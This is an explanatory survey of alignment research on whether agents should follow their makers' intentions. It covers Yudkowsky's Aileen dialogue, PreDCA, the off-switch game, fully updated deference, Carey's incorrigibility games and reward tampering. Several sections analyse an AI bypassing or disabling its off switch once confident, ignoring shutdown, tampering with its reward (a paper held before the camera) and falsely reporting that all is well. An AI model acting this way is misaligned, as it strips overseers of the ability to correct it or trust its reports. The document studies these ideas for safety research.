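Yudkowsky's 2002 mailing-list post illustrates this reasoning with an imaginary conversation in which a programmer teaches an AI called Aileen about the scenes with the mommy and daddy. In each scene, the programmer was horrified, and the AI's design left it unable to see what was missing. The programmer tells Aileen to treat such horror as a sign that something went wrong between what the programmers intended and what they built.

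Programmers' horror at their AI is not an infallible sign that the AI is wrong. Selfish programmers might build an AI that grows wiser than they are and becomes altruistic, and be horrified because they won't get to be kings of the world. Aileen asks how to tell the two cases apart. The programmer suggests imagining that the programmers in each case became more intelligent. Those in the original scenes would still think the AI was wrong, while the selfish ones would change their minds. Until Aileen is well beyond human intelligence, however, it should assume that horrified programmers are right, even if this seems impossible.

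The justification is that Aileen can probably recover later from going along with programmers who are wrong, but may do something nobody can undo if it defies programmers who are right. If, for illustration, a mistaken action were a million times as harmful as stopping to check, Aileen should check unless it is more than 99.9999 per cent sure of being right.

Aileen then objects that the AIs in the scenes made mistakes that followed from the foundations of their reasoning. Aileen can memorise the advice about horrified programmers, but in a similar situation its own foundations would probably lead it to override the advice and conclude that it was right. The programmer first proposes that Aileen give every statement some chance of being false, since the world might have been created five minutes ago with false memories. Aileen replies that this barely helps, because a general doubt doesn't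 point in any particular direction.

The programmer's second proposal works better. All of Aileen's reasoning depends on the programmers' intentions, and if it has correctly spotted a mistake of theirs, it will probably still be able to see that mistake after cooperating for a while. Aileen accepts this and adds that if the programmers start contradicting what they taught it about recognising mistakes, just to win its agreement, they are more likely to be wrong, and agreeing could be the error it can't undo. The programmer confirms this.

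Aileen's reasoning supports deferring to the programmers only while deferring is the reversible option. If the programmers ordered Aileen to do something irreversible, or to delete the knowledge that lets it notice their mistakes, the same calculation would favour refusing or at least delaying.

### Trusting people who vouch for themselves

A young AI believes what its programmers type because it believes they are reliable, and it believes they are reliable because they typed that too. Yudkowsky acknowledges this circularity in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* and argues that it is harmless as long as the claim is true. If the programmers give each of 100 statements a 95 per cent chance of being right, and 95 turn out to be right, the AI loses nothing by believing them. If they claim 99 per cent and only 95 are right, the AI will learn to read their "99" as 95, so they gain nothing by exaggerating.

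The circularity does limit how far the AI can trust its programmers. Unreliable programmers would also say that they were reliable, so the claim doesn't help the AI tell which kind it has. Suppose a mature AI reads about human nature on the internet and decides that there is at least a 0.2 per cent chance that its programmers are so caught up in self-serving beliefs that they have vastly overstated their confidence in everything. Their word alone can then never make it more than about 99.8 per cent confident of anything (the exact limit is slightly higher, because deluded programmers may still be right by accident). The AI could raise this limit only if it found some other reason to trust them. Writing the beliefs directly into the source code wouldn't remove the limit, because the AI would eventually realise that the programmers wrote the code.

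Ordinary mistakes need not be a disaster for such an AI. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the programmers are wrong about some question, and an independent 5 per cent chance that the method they taught the AI for finding errors is faulty, both will be wrong only 0.25 per cent of the time. The AI can then safely use that method to check the programmers' claims.

A lie destroys this independence. People who lie about one thing have a motive to corrupt whatever would expose them, so the chance that the method is also bad rises from 5 per cent to much nearer 100. The AI then has reason to suspect everything else they supplied, including all the source code, and most of all their assurance that they can be trusted. An AI can consider a small possibility that its programmers are lying and move on. But if it catches them lying about something fundamental, and then lying again to protect the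 first lie, it may have to throw out nearly everything. What happens next depends on whether it has learned anything about its goal that doesn't rest on the reasoning it now distrusts.

The important distinction is whether the errors share a cause, and honest people's errors can share one too. The engineers who forgot about lava may well have devised error checks that don't cover unfamiliar terrain. Yudkowsky recognises that the damage depends on how much of a common cause the AI suspects, but he seems fairly optimistic that honest errors will be "more or less independent".

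He uses the rule of derivative validity to answer an AI that comes to suspect its makers of being wrong about everything. If human thinking is fundamentally wrong, then so is the AI that humans made, along with any replacement purpose it thinks it has discovered. An AI that wants a purpose from outside humanity has to explain where that purpose comes from. This argument can only persuade an agent that already cares about its origin.

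### How capable the agent has to be

Yudkowsky did not expect a young AI to do this reasoning well. Under the heading "Useful Shaper Content Requires High Intelligence", he notes that it belongs to philosophy, one of the most sophisticated subjects. He would not have been surprised if an immature AI's guesses about its programmers' reasons were useless, or right only by coincidence. They might still be useless when the AI first became able to improve itself very rapidly. The AI could learn some of the more abstract lessons earlier, such as that a programmer's later statements should normally override earlier ones because people notice and correct their mistakes.

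*Creating Friendly AI*, Alex_Altair's summary of the book, lists when each layer becomes necessary. An AI needs the first as soon as it can resist changes to its goals, the second when its decisions depend on where the programmers' knowledge of the goal comes from, and the third once it can conceive of a crisis that overturns its basic philosophy. It could plausibly reach the first point, and perhaps the second, long before it was any good at reconstructing human reasons. In the meantime, its safety would depend on the simpler habits of asking and deferring.

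A year after the book appeared, Yudkowsky still tentatively called the design "structurally inescapable", meaning that the AI should be able to perceive as wrong anything he could imagine going wrong with it. He had held this view since 2000, and he considered two years "a fairly good track record" for himself. He also thought the book had put too little emphasis on redundancy, meaning many overlapping ways for the AI to recognise an error. He proposed testing copies of the AI until they failed, then teaching the AI what would have prevented the failure.

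Nobody had built such an AI, so he was confident only because he hadn't thought of an exception. That is weak evidence when the errors that most need correcting are the ones the designer can't imagine. In Aileen's difficulty, for example, the programmer happened to have a better argument ready, but a real AI with faulty foundations might not raise the problem, or might not find the answer convincing.

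### PreDCA

In 2022, the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposed PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance), a much more formal way for an agent to reason from its origin. It relies on infra-Bayesian physicalism, a mathematical theory that treats agents as programs running somewhere in the universe and gives the AI's own viewpoint no special status. Given any hypothesis about the universe, the theory determines which programs are running. Roughly, a program is running if physical events would have gone differently had its output been different.

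The AI first looks for its precursors, the agents that could have prevented it from existing. Formally, an agent H is a precursor if there is some policy (a complete rule for how to act) that would have kept the AI's code from ever running, had H followed it. Precursors include the person who switched the AI on, a cat that could have gnawed through the power cable, and distant aliens who could have invaded long ago.

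The definition may miss the most obvious creator. If a hypothesis treats it as certain that Alice built Rob, then supposing that she didn't build him contradicts the hypothesis, and the theory gives no usable answer about what would have happened. Kosoy suggested also examining vaguer versions of the hypothesis that leave Alice's choice open.

PreDCA considers only agents, even though a rock could also have prevented Rob from existing by falling on Alice. To decide whether a program is an agent and what its goal is, the method calculates, for each possible utility function, the share of randomly chosen policies that would have scored at least as well as the program did. If only one policy in a million would have done so, the program is pursuing that function with considerable skill. Any behaviour is perfect according to a function that rewards exactly that behaviour, so the method penalises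 complicated functions. If Alice walks round the lawn in twenty gardens, "stay off the grass" is a much shorter explanation than a list of all her footsteps.

The penalty may not be large enough. A function that rewards acting exactly as a copy of Alice's brain would is enormously long, but its length is fixed, and it fits everything she does, including her mistakes. After enough actions, it could score better than any sensible account of her goals, and the AI would then treat her mistakes as things she wanted.

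The opposite problem arises when an author's goals hardly show in what she achieves. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) examines the assumptions behind attempts to detect goals in a system's behaviour or internal mechanisms, and raises the question of how to distinguish having a goal from being able to achieve it. If Alice wants a beautiful garden but kills every plant she touches, many random policies would do as well as hers, so Kosoy's measure would barely detect her goal.

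Once the AI has its list of precursors, it has to choose whom to help. Kosoy's suggestions include using a rough model of humans based on neuroscience, and favoring the agent whose actions reach the AI most quickly, who is probably the user. The AI then works out the user's utility function, or combines those of several people, and adopts the result as its goal. It relies only on what these people did before the AI existed, so it can't make its job easier by changing what they want.

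The AI must also rule out some hypotheses about its origin. An AI that prefers simple hypotheses may come to suspect that it lives in a simulation run by some other agent, because a simulated world can be simpler to describe than the real one. It would then treat the simulator as its maker and adopt the simulator's goals. Kosoy proposes rejecting any hypothesis with a precursor that is clearly not a human, an animal or an earlier AI. This requires a reliable way to classify precursors, and she had no concrete plan for one.

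Alice doesn't give a PreDCA agent a specification, so she can't leave lava out of one. But the engineers still have to define "precursor" and "agent", and nothing in the outline would lead the AI to treat an error in those definitions as an extraneous cause, as Yudkowsky's third layer would. One of Kosoy's main concerns was that the definition of a precursor might have holes. She also acknowledged that once the AI is confident that it has identified its makers, it will defer to them only as far as the goals it has inferred require. Aileen, by contrast, was meant to keep assuming that the programmers were right for longer than seemed reasonable.

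### Is the process harder to model than the product?

One objection to both proposals is that they may replace a hard problem with a harder one. Evolution produced human beings, but we can predict what people will do far better by watching them than by studying evolution. Similarly, an agent that wants to know what Alice values should perhaps study her choices rather than what produced her.

Defenders of the wider view can accept that the process is harder to model but still think the effort is necessary. Behaviour is an imperfect measure of what people value, and a powerful optimiser can exploit its flaws just as it exploits flaws in a written goal. Some preferences also don't show in behaviour until a particular situation arises, and an agent that understood how such preferences form might discover them in advance. Critics reply that this argument assumes the gap between behaviour and values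 is large enough to be disastrous, which is what they dispute. They add that nobody relies on behaviour alone. We judge our friends partly by what they do and partly by what we know about people in general, and some of that knowledge comes from theories about how humans came to be the way they are.

Kosoy is optimistic for a different reason. She thinks the instruction to find a certain agent, such as Alice, and work out its values is fairly simple, because "agent" and "value" are natural concepts, whereas the values themselves are too complicated to write down. An AI that follows this instruction has to trace its own history only as far back as Alice. It can then study her directly, without a theory of how she acquired her values.

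The objection is strongest against the remote parts of an agent's history. Rob would learn little about lava from human evolution, but a great deal from knowing that Alice had pictured only lawns and dirt paths. That fact is also about the generating process, but it is recent, specific and easy to record. Yudkowsky's second layer requires the agent to learn much more, because it must trace moral judgements back to causes that nearly all humans share. This is the layer where he thought a young AI's guesses might be useless.

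## Whether knowing the intention gives the agent a reason to follow it

Suppose Rob has correctly inferred from the formula, the training garden and what it knows of Alice that she would hate to see it drive into lava. The formula still gives lava a high score, so whether Rob steers away depends on whether knowing her wishes can motivate it. People disagree about whether its engineers have to build in that motivation or whether enough intelligence produces it.

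A superintelligent machine told to fulfil human values could understand them perfectly well and still produce a terrible result because it doesn't care about them. An optimist might overlook this possibility and assume that a terrible result requires a machine that misunderstood, was too weak to do the job, or was malicious. A superintelligence is neither stupid nor weak, and nobody built this one to hate people, so the optimist would conclude that the terrible result can't happen.

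### Understanding an intention and serving it

The argument that such a machine is possible, and even likely, has four premises:

1. A capable enough agent will understand what its authors meant, perhaps better than they do, because people's wishes are part of the world it has to predict.
2. An agent chooses actions by how well they serve the goal it has. Its beliefs about its authors' wishes affect the choice only as far as that goal makes them relevant.
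3. The authors wrote the goal before the agent was capable, and with an incomplete understanding of what they themselves value.
4. Replacing the goal is also an action, so the agent judges it by its present goal. An agent that wants paperclips expects fewer of them if it starts wanting something else.

The agent will therefore understand the intended objective but still pursue the specification, unless its designers built it from the start to care about the difference between the two.

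Soares uses humans as an example. We know that natural selection "intended" sex to be pleasurable for the sake of reproduction, and we don't conclude that contraception is wrong. The comparison is loose, since natural selection intends nothing, but it shows that a mind can understand the process that made it without adopting that process's apparent aims. The same argument applies when the intended goal is worse than the one the agent ended up with. If a weapons maker flips a sign by mistake and builds a pacifist robot, telling the robot that it was supposed to destroy a village gives it no reason to do so.

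To make a machine follow the instruction "do what we mean", programmers have to turn it into code for an early version of the machine, which can't yet work out what the instruction means. They can't ask the finished superintelligence how to write its own first version. Understanding instructions in general may also be harder than understanding preferences, or may turn out to be many separate problems. If programmers do find the code that makes a machine care about their true intentions, they will have solved the original problem, which the instruction was supposed to let them avoid.

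For an agent like Rob, whose planner maximises its reward function, all this is hard to dispute. The premise about replacing goals is less secure for minds that aren't built this way. People lose their religious faith or take up new causes, and they don't seem to consult a deeper goal first. Supporters of the argument reply that any such change must come from a higher goal that permits it or from outside interference, to which human brains are very prone. That may be right, but it makes the premise true partly by definition, because whatever rule governs the change then counts as the real goal. Until someone identifies that rule in a particular system, the premise is little help in predicting what the system will do.

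### An agent that knows it can be wrong

Loosemore argues in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* that a machine of this kind would be incoherent. One of his targets is a story by Gary Marcus in which a computer programmed to maximise human pleasure puts everyone on a dopamine drip and carries on when its programmers protest. Loosemore thinks such stories rely on a hidden assumption that the machine, once it has reached a conclusion, never considers that its reasoning may have gone wrong. He calls this assumption the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility.

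A superintelligent machine would know that abstract concepts have imprecise boundaries, that it cuts searches short for lack of resources, and that updates to its reasoning engine can have unexpected effects. When its makers tell it that the drip is the result of a design error, they are describing a kind of error it already knows can happen. If it went ahead with the drip anyway, it would be acting as if it were infallible while knowing that it is not.

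Loosemore also argues that a machine that ignores evidence of its own mistakes now presumably did so throughout its development, and so would never have become superintelligent. He expects a machine with this flaw to detect the contradiction and recommend its own redesign. In the design he favours, many weak constraints jointly determine each decision, so no single line of code can make the machine pursue a mad project.

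A commenter on Loosemore's essay imagined programmers writing a definition of benevolence in code, labelling it B001 and programming an AI to maximise B001. The AI might realise that B001 is not what people mean by benevolence, the commenter argued, but it is maximising B001, so it has no reason to act on the difference. Loosemore answered that he had used "benevolence" in its ordinary sense, that his essay was about the mismatch between the code and that ordinary sense, and that the commenter was merely repeating the position he had refuted.

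This answer doesn't produce the contradiction he needs. The AI can doubt whether the drip will yield the most B001, and it would listen to anyone with evidence on that point. But the programmers' complaint is that B001 was the wrong thing to maximise. The AI can agree that they never meant it to maximise B001, and then it has no false belief that recognising its own fallibility could correct.

The same distinction is a problem for the argument about the machine's past. A system that ignores evidence about physics will be bad at physics, but a system with a strange goal can still be excellent at physics. Development would therefore remove many errors of belief without correcting errors in the goal.

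An exception arises when an AI uses the same concept, such as happiness, both to predict people and to decide what to aim for. Each failed prediction may then improve its aim as well. Bill Hibbard once proposed a system built around a recogniser trained on human expressions of happiness. Loosemore quotes Hibbard's defence that a machine able to control the galaxy could surely tell a tiny smiley face from a human one. The machine could no doubt tell them apart, but its goal depends on the recogniser, which does not improve just because the rest of the machine does. Soares expects such a system to produce huge numbers of cheap animatronic figures that trigger the recogniser, and notes that Hibbard has since acknowledged the flaw.

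Loosemore makes a stronger argument about what he calls checking code, a part of the program that compares the AI's plans with what its programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had objected that an AI built to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains. Loosemore reasonably asks why an AI that has to check its plans before acting wouldn't have to check that one. A rule that the AI must ask first, ranked above everything else, is a different design from a goal of getting people to say yes. But someone has to write the rule and define what counts as a plan and as asking. As Loosemore's opponents had already argued, an AI with good checking code would listen to its makers because they had built it to.

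### An agent that has to work out its own goal

Loosemore's argument would succeed for an agent that can be mistaken about its own goal. In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) gives reasons to think that an agent can be mistaken about any complex goal it has. He is responding to *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of very capable AI, and builds mostly on principles that Bostrom accepts.

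An instruction to maximise the number of paperclips doesn't specify whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips so flimsy that they would snap at once. It also doesn't specify whether clips count if there is no paper left to hold together. Nobody could program all the answers in advance, so a machine given this instruction will have to learn what its goal is.

Petersen describes an apparent obstacle to a machine learning its final goal, which he calls Hume's dilemma. If the machine changes its final goal for a reason, the reason refers to some standard, and that standard was the real final goal. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary and the machine hasn't learned anything. Petersen answers that people make vague aims more precise by looking for the version that fits best with everything else they believe and want. He argues that this standard of overall coherence is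 substantial enough to guide reasoning but too formal to be a goal itself.

Coherence also has to hold over time, so a coherent agent must plan to cooperate with its later selves. Petersen borrows the case of Hortense, who cares about pain except when it lies on a future Tuesday. To save a little money on anaesthetic, she books a painful operation for a Tuesday. She knows she will be horrified when the day comes and will cancel, so she has to plot against herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. She seems more like two agents in conflict than one agent with an odd preference.

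Software can copy and rewrite itself, so there is no sharp line between its later selves and its descendants. A shared purpose, or "teleological thread", connects them. Petersen adds the idea of following this thread backwards, to the machine's designers. The machine directs its successors towards its goals, and its designers directed it towards theirs, so learning their goals is at least highly relevant to learning its own. A machine that reasons this way will see why people want paperclips and will make useful ones. If its designer was a mad scientist who wanted revenge on a former employer, the machine will see that she too belongs to longer threads, and will end up weighing everybody's goals together. Petersen thinks this is close to ethical reasoning.

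The backward step is the weak one. Hortense's incoherence is a problem for her because her later self undoes her plans. A machine that ignores what its designers wanted has no such problem, since their past wishes can't undo its present plans. The designers might still be around to switch it off, but that gives it a reason to be careful of them, not to share their aims. Adult children can know exactly what their parents hoped for and choose another life without any obvious incoherence. Petersen acknowledges a related worry about coherence in general, that a thoroughly consistent tyrant could set out to maximise suffering.

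Petersen's argument also depends on the specification having gaps. Instructions in ordinary language have many, and an agent that needs to fill them may well find the writers' purposes the most useful guide. But Rob's reward function gives even lava a score, so Rob has no gaps to fill before maximising it. Petersen accepts that his argument might not apply to a goal simple enough to write out in full, such as a precisely defined prototype paperclip. He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent.

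Even when a written goal has gaps, the agent needs a method for filling them. Petersen discusses a design in which the AI weighs many possible goals by how well each meets a "value criterion", and he concedes that this moves most of the problem to the choice of criterion. The AI will study its designers if the criterion refers to what they wanted, but it will study a photograph of a paperclip if the criterion refers to how closely an object resembles that photograph.

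### Defining the goal by what the specification was for

The natural repair is to make the goal itself refer to its authors. Rob's engineers would tell Rob to treat its reward function as an estimate and to pursue what the function estimates. Inverse reward design does this mathematically, and Yudkowsky's causal validity semantics would do it for the agent's whole design.

A system that can learn what its goal was meant to be may still have a reason to stop learning. Soares describes a system that receives labelled examples of good and bad outcomes and currently gives high ratings to outcomes full of animatronic people who act happy. It can foresee that more examples would lower those ratings and lead it to build fewer animatronics. That outcome is worse by its current ratings, so it may remove the part of itself that learns. Treating the goal as a hypothesis, as in Yudkowsky's first layer,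 would give it a reason to keep learning.

Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on a website about AI alignment, calls this "the obvious thing that we'd want to do" but objects that whoever defines "estimate of" might make a mistake. A powerful agent would magnify that mistake just as it magnifies mistakes in an ordinary goal.

The curse in the title has two parts. One is Goodhart's Law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The other is the optimizer's curse, a statistical effect in which picking the option with the highest estimated value favours the options the agent has overestimated most. Suppose an agent has ten options. Five are worth $10, and its estimates of them are typically off by about $2. The other five are worth minus $20, and its estimates of those are typically off by about $100. If the errors are unbiased and follow a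 bell curve, the option with the highest estimate will be one of the bad ones about nine times out of ten. Searching through more options makes the problem worse.

To apply this to goals, Arbital separates three things. V is what people truly value. T is the target the AI's designers formally defined for it, in the hope that it means V. U is the AI's current estimate of T. As the AI learns, U gets closer to T. But nothing the AI learns about T will bring T closer to V, because the AI has no instruction to look for V except through T.

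In Arbital's example, an AI's designers define human values by some relation to human brains. At first the AI knows little about brains, so it pays attention when people warn it not to kill the cat. Later it scans a brain in detail and works out what the definition implies, which is to give people heroin. People shout at it to stop. Their shouting used to be evidence about what the definition implied, but the AI now knows that, so it learns nothing from the shouting. The AI's uncertainty protected people from the mistake in the definition only until it learned what the definition implied.

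Soares gives an example of how such a definition might go wrong. An operator has a friend who must go into hiding. The system could take the friend to safety, or it could abandon the friend somewhere dangerous, report that all is well and spend the money saved on improving the operator's life. If the operator's preferences are defined over what the operator observes, the second option scores higher.

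We could add another layer, so that T is itself an estimate of something else, but we would then have to define that thing. However many layers there are, the agent takes the outermost definition as given.

How serious the objection is depends on how much small errors grow. According to Arbital, nobody has written out convincing conditions for the curse, and there is a case where it does little harm. If two quantities tend to rise and fall together and follow what statisticians call a multivariate normal distribution, choosing the highest value of one will still tend to give a high value of the other.

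Ordinary affection also seems to count against the strong version of the claim. A man cares imperfectly about his brother's happiness, through an imperfect idea of what his brother wants. If every imperfection grew without limit, we would expect him to ruin his brother's life as he became wiser and more powerful, and that seems wrong. One answer is that evolution spent a very long time building that concern and that people don't search very hard for the best possible plan. But the man might also know that rating a trillion plans and taking the top one would select for his own mistakes, and so decide not to plan that way. Arbital itself suggests research on "mild optimization", in which an agent doesn't push its goal to the limit. The example of the brothers gives some reason to think that an imperfect concern for someone else's wishes can survive a moderate gain in ability, but it is no evidence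 about an agent that does search through a trillion plans.

### The off-switch game

An agent that is uncertain about its goal has a reason to let people correct it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out how strong that reason is. The game is a small assistance game, in which a robot tries to maximise a person's reward but only the person knows what it is.

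Rob has a plan and three options. It can carry out the plan at once, bypassing Alice. It can switch itself off, which is worth zero. Or it can propose the plan and wait for Alice to let it go ahead or press the off switch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the plan is worth 10 points to Alice if it is good and minus 10 if it is bad, and that Rob thinks it is 60 per cent likely to be good. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, which is 2 points. If Alice always judges correctly, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0, which is 6 points, because she stops the plan whenever it is bad. Rob therefore expects to gain 4 points by letting Alice use the off switch instead of acting at once.

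The table shows what happens as Rob becomes more certain. The last column assumes that Alice judges correctly only 90 per cent of the time, for good and bad plans alike.

| Rob's confidence that the plan is good | Act at once | Wait for an Alice who is always right | Wait for an Alice who is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

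If Alice is always right, waiting is never worse than acting, but the advantage of waiting shrinks to zero as Rob's doubt disappears. If she sometimes errs, Rob does better to bypass her once his doubt is small enough. With these payoffs, that happens when he is more likely than she is to be right about the plan.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general versions of these results. If the human is perfectly rational, a robot that thinks its plan could be either good or bad strictly prefers to leave the switch alone. If the robot is certain of the human's preferences, waiting is best only if the human is perfectly rational. The researchers note that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

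It also matters that Rob treats Alice's decision as evidence. If she pressed the switch at random, Rob would do no better by waiting for her than by choosing the better of acting and switching itself off. The researchers model human error with a number they also call β, but unlike the β in inverse reward design, a higher value here means more error, and zero means a perfectly rational human. They assume that the human errs mostly when little is at stake and that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls these assumptions typically unrealistic. It extends the analysis to any pattern of beliefs and human errors, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

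### When the authors have nothing left to teach

The bottom row of the table illustrates what critics call the problem of fully updated deference. According to Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this argument in response to the research programme of Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. Russell helped develop the off-switch game.

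In that programme, the authors can argue that the AI should let them shut it down because they know something about its goal that it doesn't. But an AI that accepts this would do even better to learn what they know by observing them and then carry on. Once it has learned all it can, it has no further use for their corrections.

Long before that, it may stop giving them much weight. Suppose Rob is 95 per cent sure that its plan is good, and Alice, who is right 90 per cent of the time, presses the switch. By Bayes' rule, Rob should still think the plan is about 68 per cent likely to be good. If it has disabled the switch, it will go ahead. If Rob had started at 60 per cent, the same press would have lowered its confidence to about 14 per cent, and it would have stopped.

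This is harmless if Rob's confidence is justified, but dangerous if Rob has learned everything it can about the wrong target. Astral Codex Ten illustrates the danger with an AI whose makers announce that it tries to optimise their preferences. The AI tells them it will fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It is unsure which colour that is and would welcome their guidance, but it has no doubt about the paperclips.

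Arbital points out that if programmers made the AI's uncertainty permanent, so that nothing counted as evidence about its target, the AI would ignore people shouting "stop" because that wouldn't count as evidence. An AI that always allows for every possible mistake might also never act at all, and its programmers would be tempted to add exceptions for cases that looked safe.

An AI may, however, find it hard to become fully certain of a human's goal from behaviour. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) examines an action that is best for the human's true goal and also for some other goal. A robot that sees this action stays less than 100 per cent confident in the true goal, however rational the human is. The same kind of ambiguity kept Rob from learning Alice's attitude to lava. But Rob's remaining doubt protects her only if it concerns something that matters. In a footnote, Hadfield-Menell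 and colleagues mention another reason for Rob to listen to Alice. Even if Rob knew her preferences exactly, she might know a fact about the world that it doesn't.

### Mistakes the agent has no doubts about

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, built a series of small games to show what happens when the mistake is in something the agent is not uncertain about. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games.) A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 point and a risky one worth 2 points if a number θ is 0 and −50 points if θ is 1. The two values are equally likely, and only the human knows which is correct. The robot knows that it doesn't know θ and is ready to learn about it from the human's instructions.

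In one case out of ten, however, a programmer has flipped a sign, and the robot's formula reads 2 + 52θ. The robot calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so nothing the human could tell it about θ would change its choice, and it ignores their instructions. In 5 per cent of all cases the sign is wrong and θ is 1, and the human loses 50 points. This lowers the human's average score by 2.5 points, and since the best possible outcome is 2, no strategy gives the human a positive expected score.

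An off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it, because the faulty robot sees no reason to stop. If the engineers hard-code the robot to shut down on command, the human can order the safe action and press the switch if the robot disobeys. This strategy earns 1 point in nine cases out of ten and zero in the other, or 0.9 on average.

The trouble returns if the robot can avoid situations where the switch works. Carey considers rewarding it for accepting shutdown. If the reward is large, the robot shuts itself down even when nothing is wrong, and the human gains nothing. If the reward exactly matches what the robot expects to gain by continuing, small incentives determine whether it avoids the switch. The robot accepts the switch if avoiding it would leave it slightly worse off, but avoids the switch if it can gain slightly by using the switch's parts for something else.

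These games don't contradict the theorem about the off-switch game, because the theorem assumes that the robot's beliefs about the human's reward are correct given what it has seen. Carey argues that a real system could meet that condition only if its designers had made it uncertain about everything that might matter, with no bugs in the approximations it uses to reason. He would prefer a shutdown mechanism that relies on much less, such as one small module that people have checked. The games show that an agent can be uncertain about its goal and still be impossible to correct. But Carey chose the numbers in them himself, and a flipped sign is an unusually clean mistake, so we can't infer from the games how often real errors would have this effect.

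### What defenders of assistance games reply

Defenders of assistance games accept much of this. They don't think an assistant that understands its task correctly ought to obey every command to shut down, just as good parents don't comply when a toddler in a rage wishes them dead. They also see nothing wrong with an agent that ends up maximising a fixed goal, as long as the goal is the right one.

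They add that a well-designed assistant would take great care to get it right. Suppose it has a billion years to do good, and learning one more fact about what people want would take a thousand of them, or a millionth of that time. The delay would be worthwhile if the fact had more than a one-in-a-million chance of doubling the value of the rest. On this view, an assistant would fully update only after listening for a very long time.

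This answers the complaint that fully updated agents are bad in themselves, but it doesn't help when the target is mistaken. Some defenders acknowledge this. Since nobody knows how to give an agent exactly the right range of possible goals and author model, they regard assistance games as a precise description of what we want from an AI, not as instructions for building one.

Defenders of the approach and their critics still disagree about how exact the author model has to be. If people's values are fragile, a slightly wrong model might lead to a slightly wrong goal and then to disaster. Defenders doubt that an agent would so easily end up with a goal that permits murder, given how much evidence there is that people don't want to be murdered. Critics worry about agents that learn only from what people do. The usual model assumes that people mostly choose the actions that serve them best,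 but people don't write the computer program that would bring about a perfect world, even if such a program exists. Defenders reply that a realistic agent would also learn from what people say, and people can tell it which futures would be horrible.

At least one defender thinks the main obstacle is producing such an agent with deep learning, rather than any of the problems above. In an assistance game, the engineers write the part of the agent that treats human behaviour as evidence. In deep learning, they search for a program that performs well in training, and any reasoning the agent does happens inside that program. Nobody yet knows how to make the search pick a program that tries to learn what people want, because other programs could behave identically in training.

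## Whether an agent that understands the process will try to control it

An agent that understands what its authors wanted but has no reason to care has little use for the knowledge. Some researchers think the knowledge can also be dangerous, because if the authors are still supplying the goal, an agent that knows how they supply it may find a way to interfere.

Suppose Alice wrote Rob's instructions last year and then moved abroad. What Rob learns about her can help it interpret the text, but nothing it does now will change what she wrote. Now suppose Alice instead sits at the kitchen window and presses a button to send Rob points when she likes what she sees. Rob can use what it knows about her to work out how she wants the garden to look. It can also work out that she can't see behind the shed, or that the button is within its reach.

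Whether Rob can interfere depends on whether Alice is still revising her text or sending rewards, not on how old the goal is. If she revises the text every month, Rob may be able to influence the next revision. If she trained Rob with rewards but has stopped sending them, there are no more rewards to interfere with.

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) distinguish the intended reward, which would encourage the agent to do its task, from the observed reward, the number it receives. An agent tampers with its reward when it interferes with the process meant to make them match. It might change the reward function itself. Some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run any code by making certain moves in the game, and a capable agent could use it to set its own score. Or the agent might change the information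 that goes into the function, as Rob would if it propped a photograph of a tidy garden against the kitchen window.

The researchers analyse such cases with diagrams in which arrows stand for causal influence. Tampering with something can raise an agent's reward only if a chain of arrows leads from the agent's actions through that thing to the reward. Such a chain runs through Alice's button but not through last year's text, because Rob can't affect the past. The diagrams can rule out a motive for tampering but can't establish one, since an arrow only means that one thing may affect another.

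### A box, a camera and a sheet of paper

In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains his argument with an imaginary magic box. The box accurately displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the box, a program reads the digits in the picture, and the agent receives the result as its reward. The agent has to learn from experience which actions make the number go up.

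The agent's reward could equal either the number on the box or the number the camera records. Nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, so both hypotheses fit all the past data equally well. But the agent should improve the world if the first is true, and get a high number in front of the lens if the second is true.

An agent that expects to keep working for a long time has good reason to find out whether its reward follows the box or the camera. It could test this by holding up a sheet of paper with a different number on it in front of the camera. The reward will match the number on the paper, so the agent will have to reject the idea that its reward follows the box. If it wants as much reward as possible, it will then base its plans on what the camera sees.

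Cohen thinks this would be disastrous because the agent would never finish securing its reward. Someone might take the paper away, or a comet might hit the camera. The agent would think it worth raising its chance of receiving the maximum reward for the next million years from 0.999999 to 0.9999999, so it would put every resource it could get into doing so. One of the interviewers suggested that the agent might simply alter its own code. Cohen replied that if it did nothing else, people would shut it down the next day.

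The other interviewer asked whether engineers could hold up the paper during training and tell the agent that those rewards don't count. They would need a signal for this, such as a button, and the agent could then suspect that its reward is whatever the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button. Each such exception makes the camera hypothesis more complicated, and Cohen would like someone to study whether enough exceptions could lead an agent to disregard that hypothesis.

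The sheet of paper can show the agent what its reward follows, but not what people wanted. The same result fits the hypothesis that people wanted a better world and the paper fooled their camera. Cohen and colleagues stress that no observation can refute the idea that people were satisfied by the sending of the reward itself, but it seems equally true that none can refute the more sensible idea that they wanted a better world. An agent that treats its reward as evidence of what people want therefore has to choose between the two using its prior, as with Rob's beliefs about lava.

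### The assumptions and their critics

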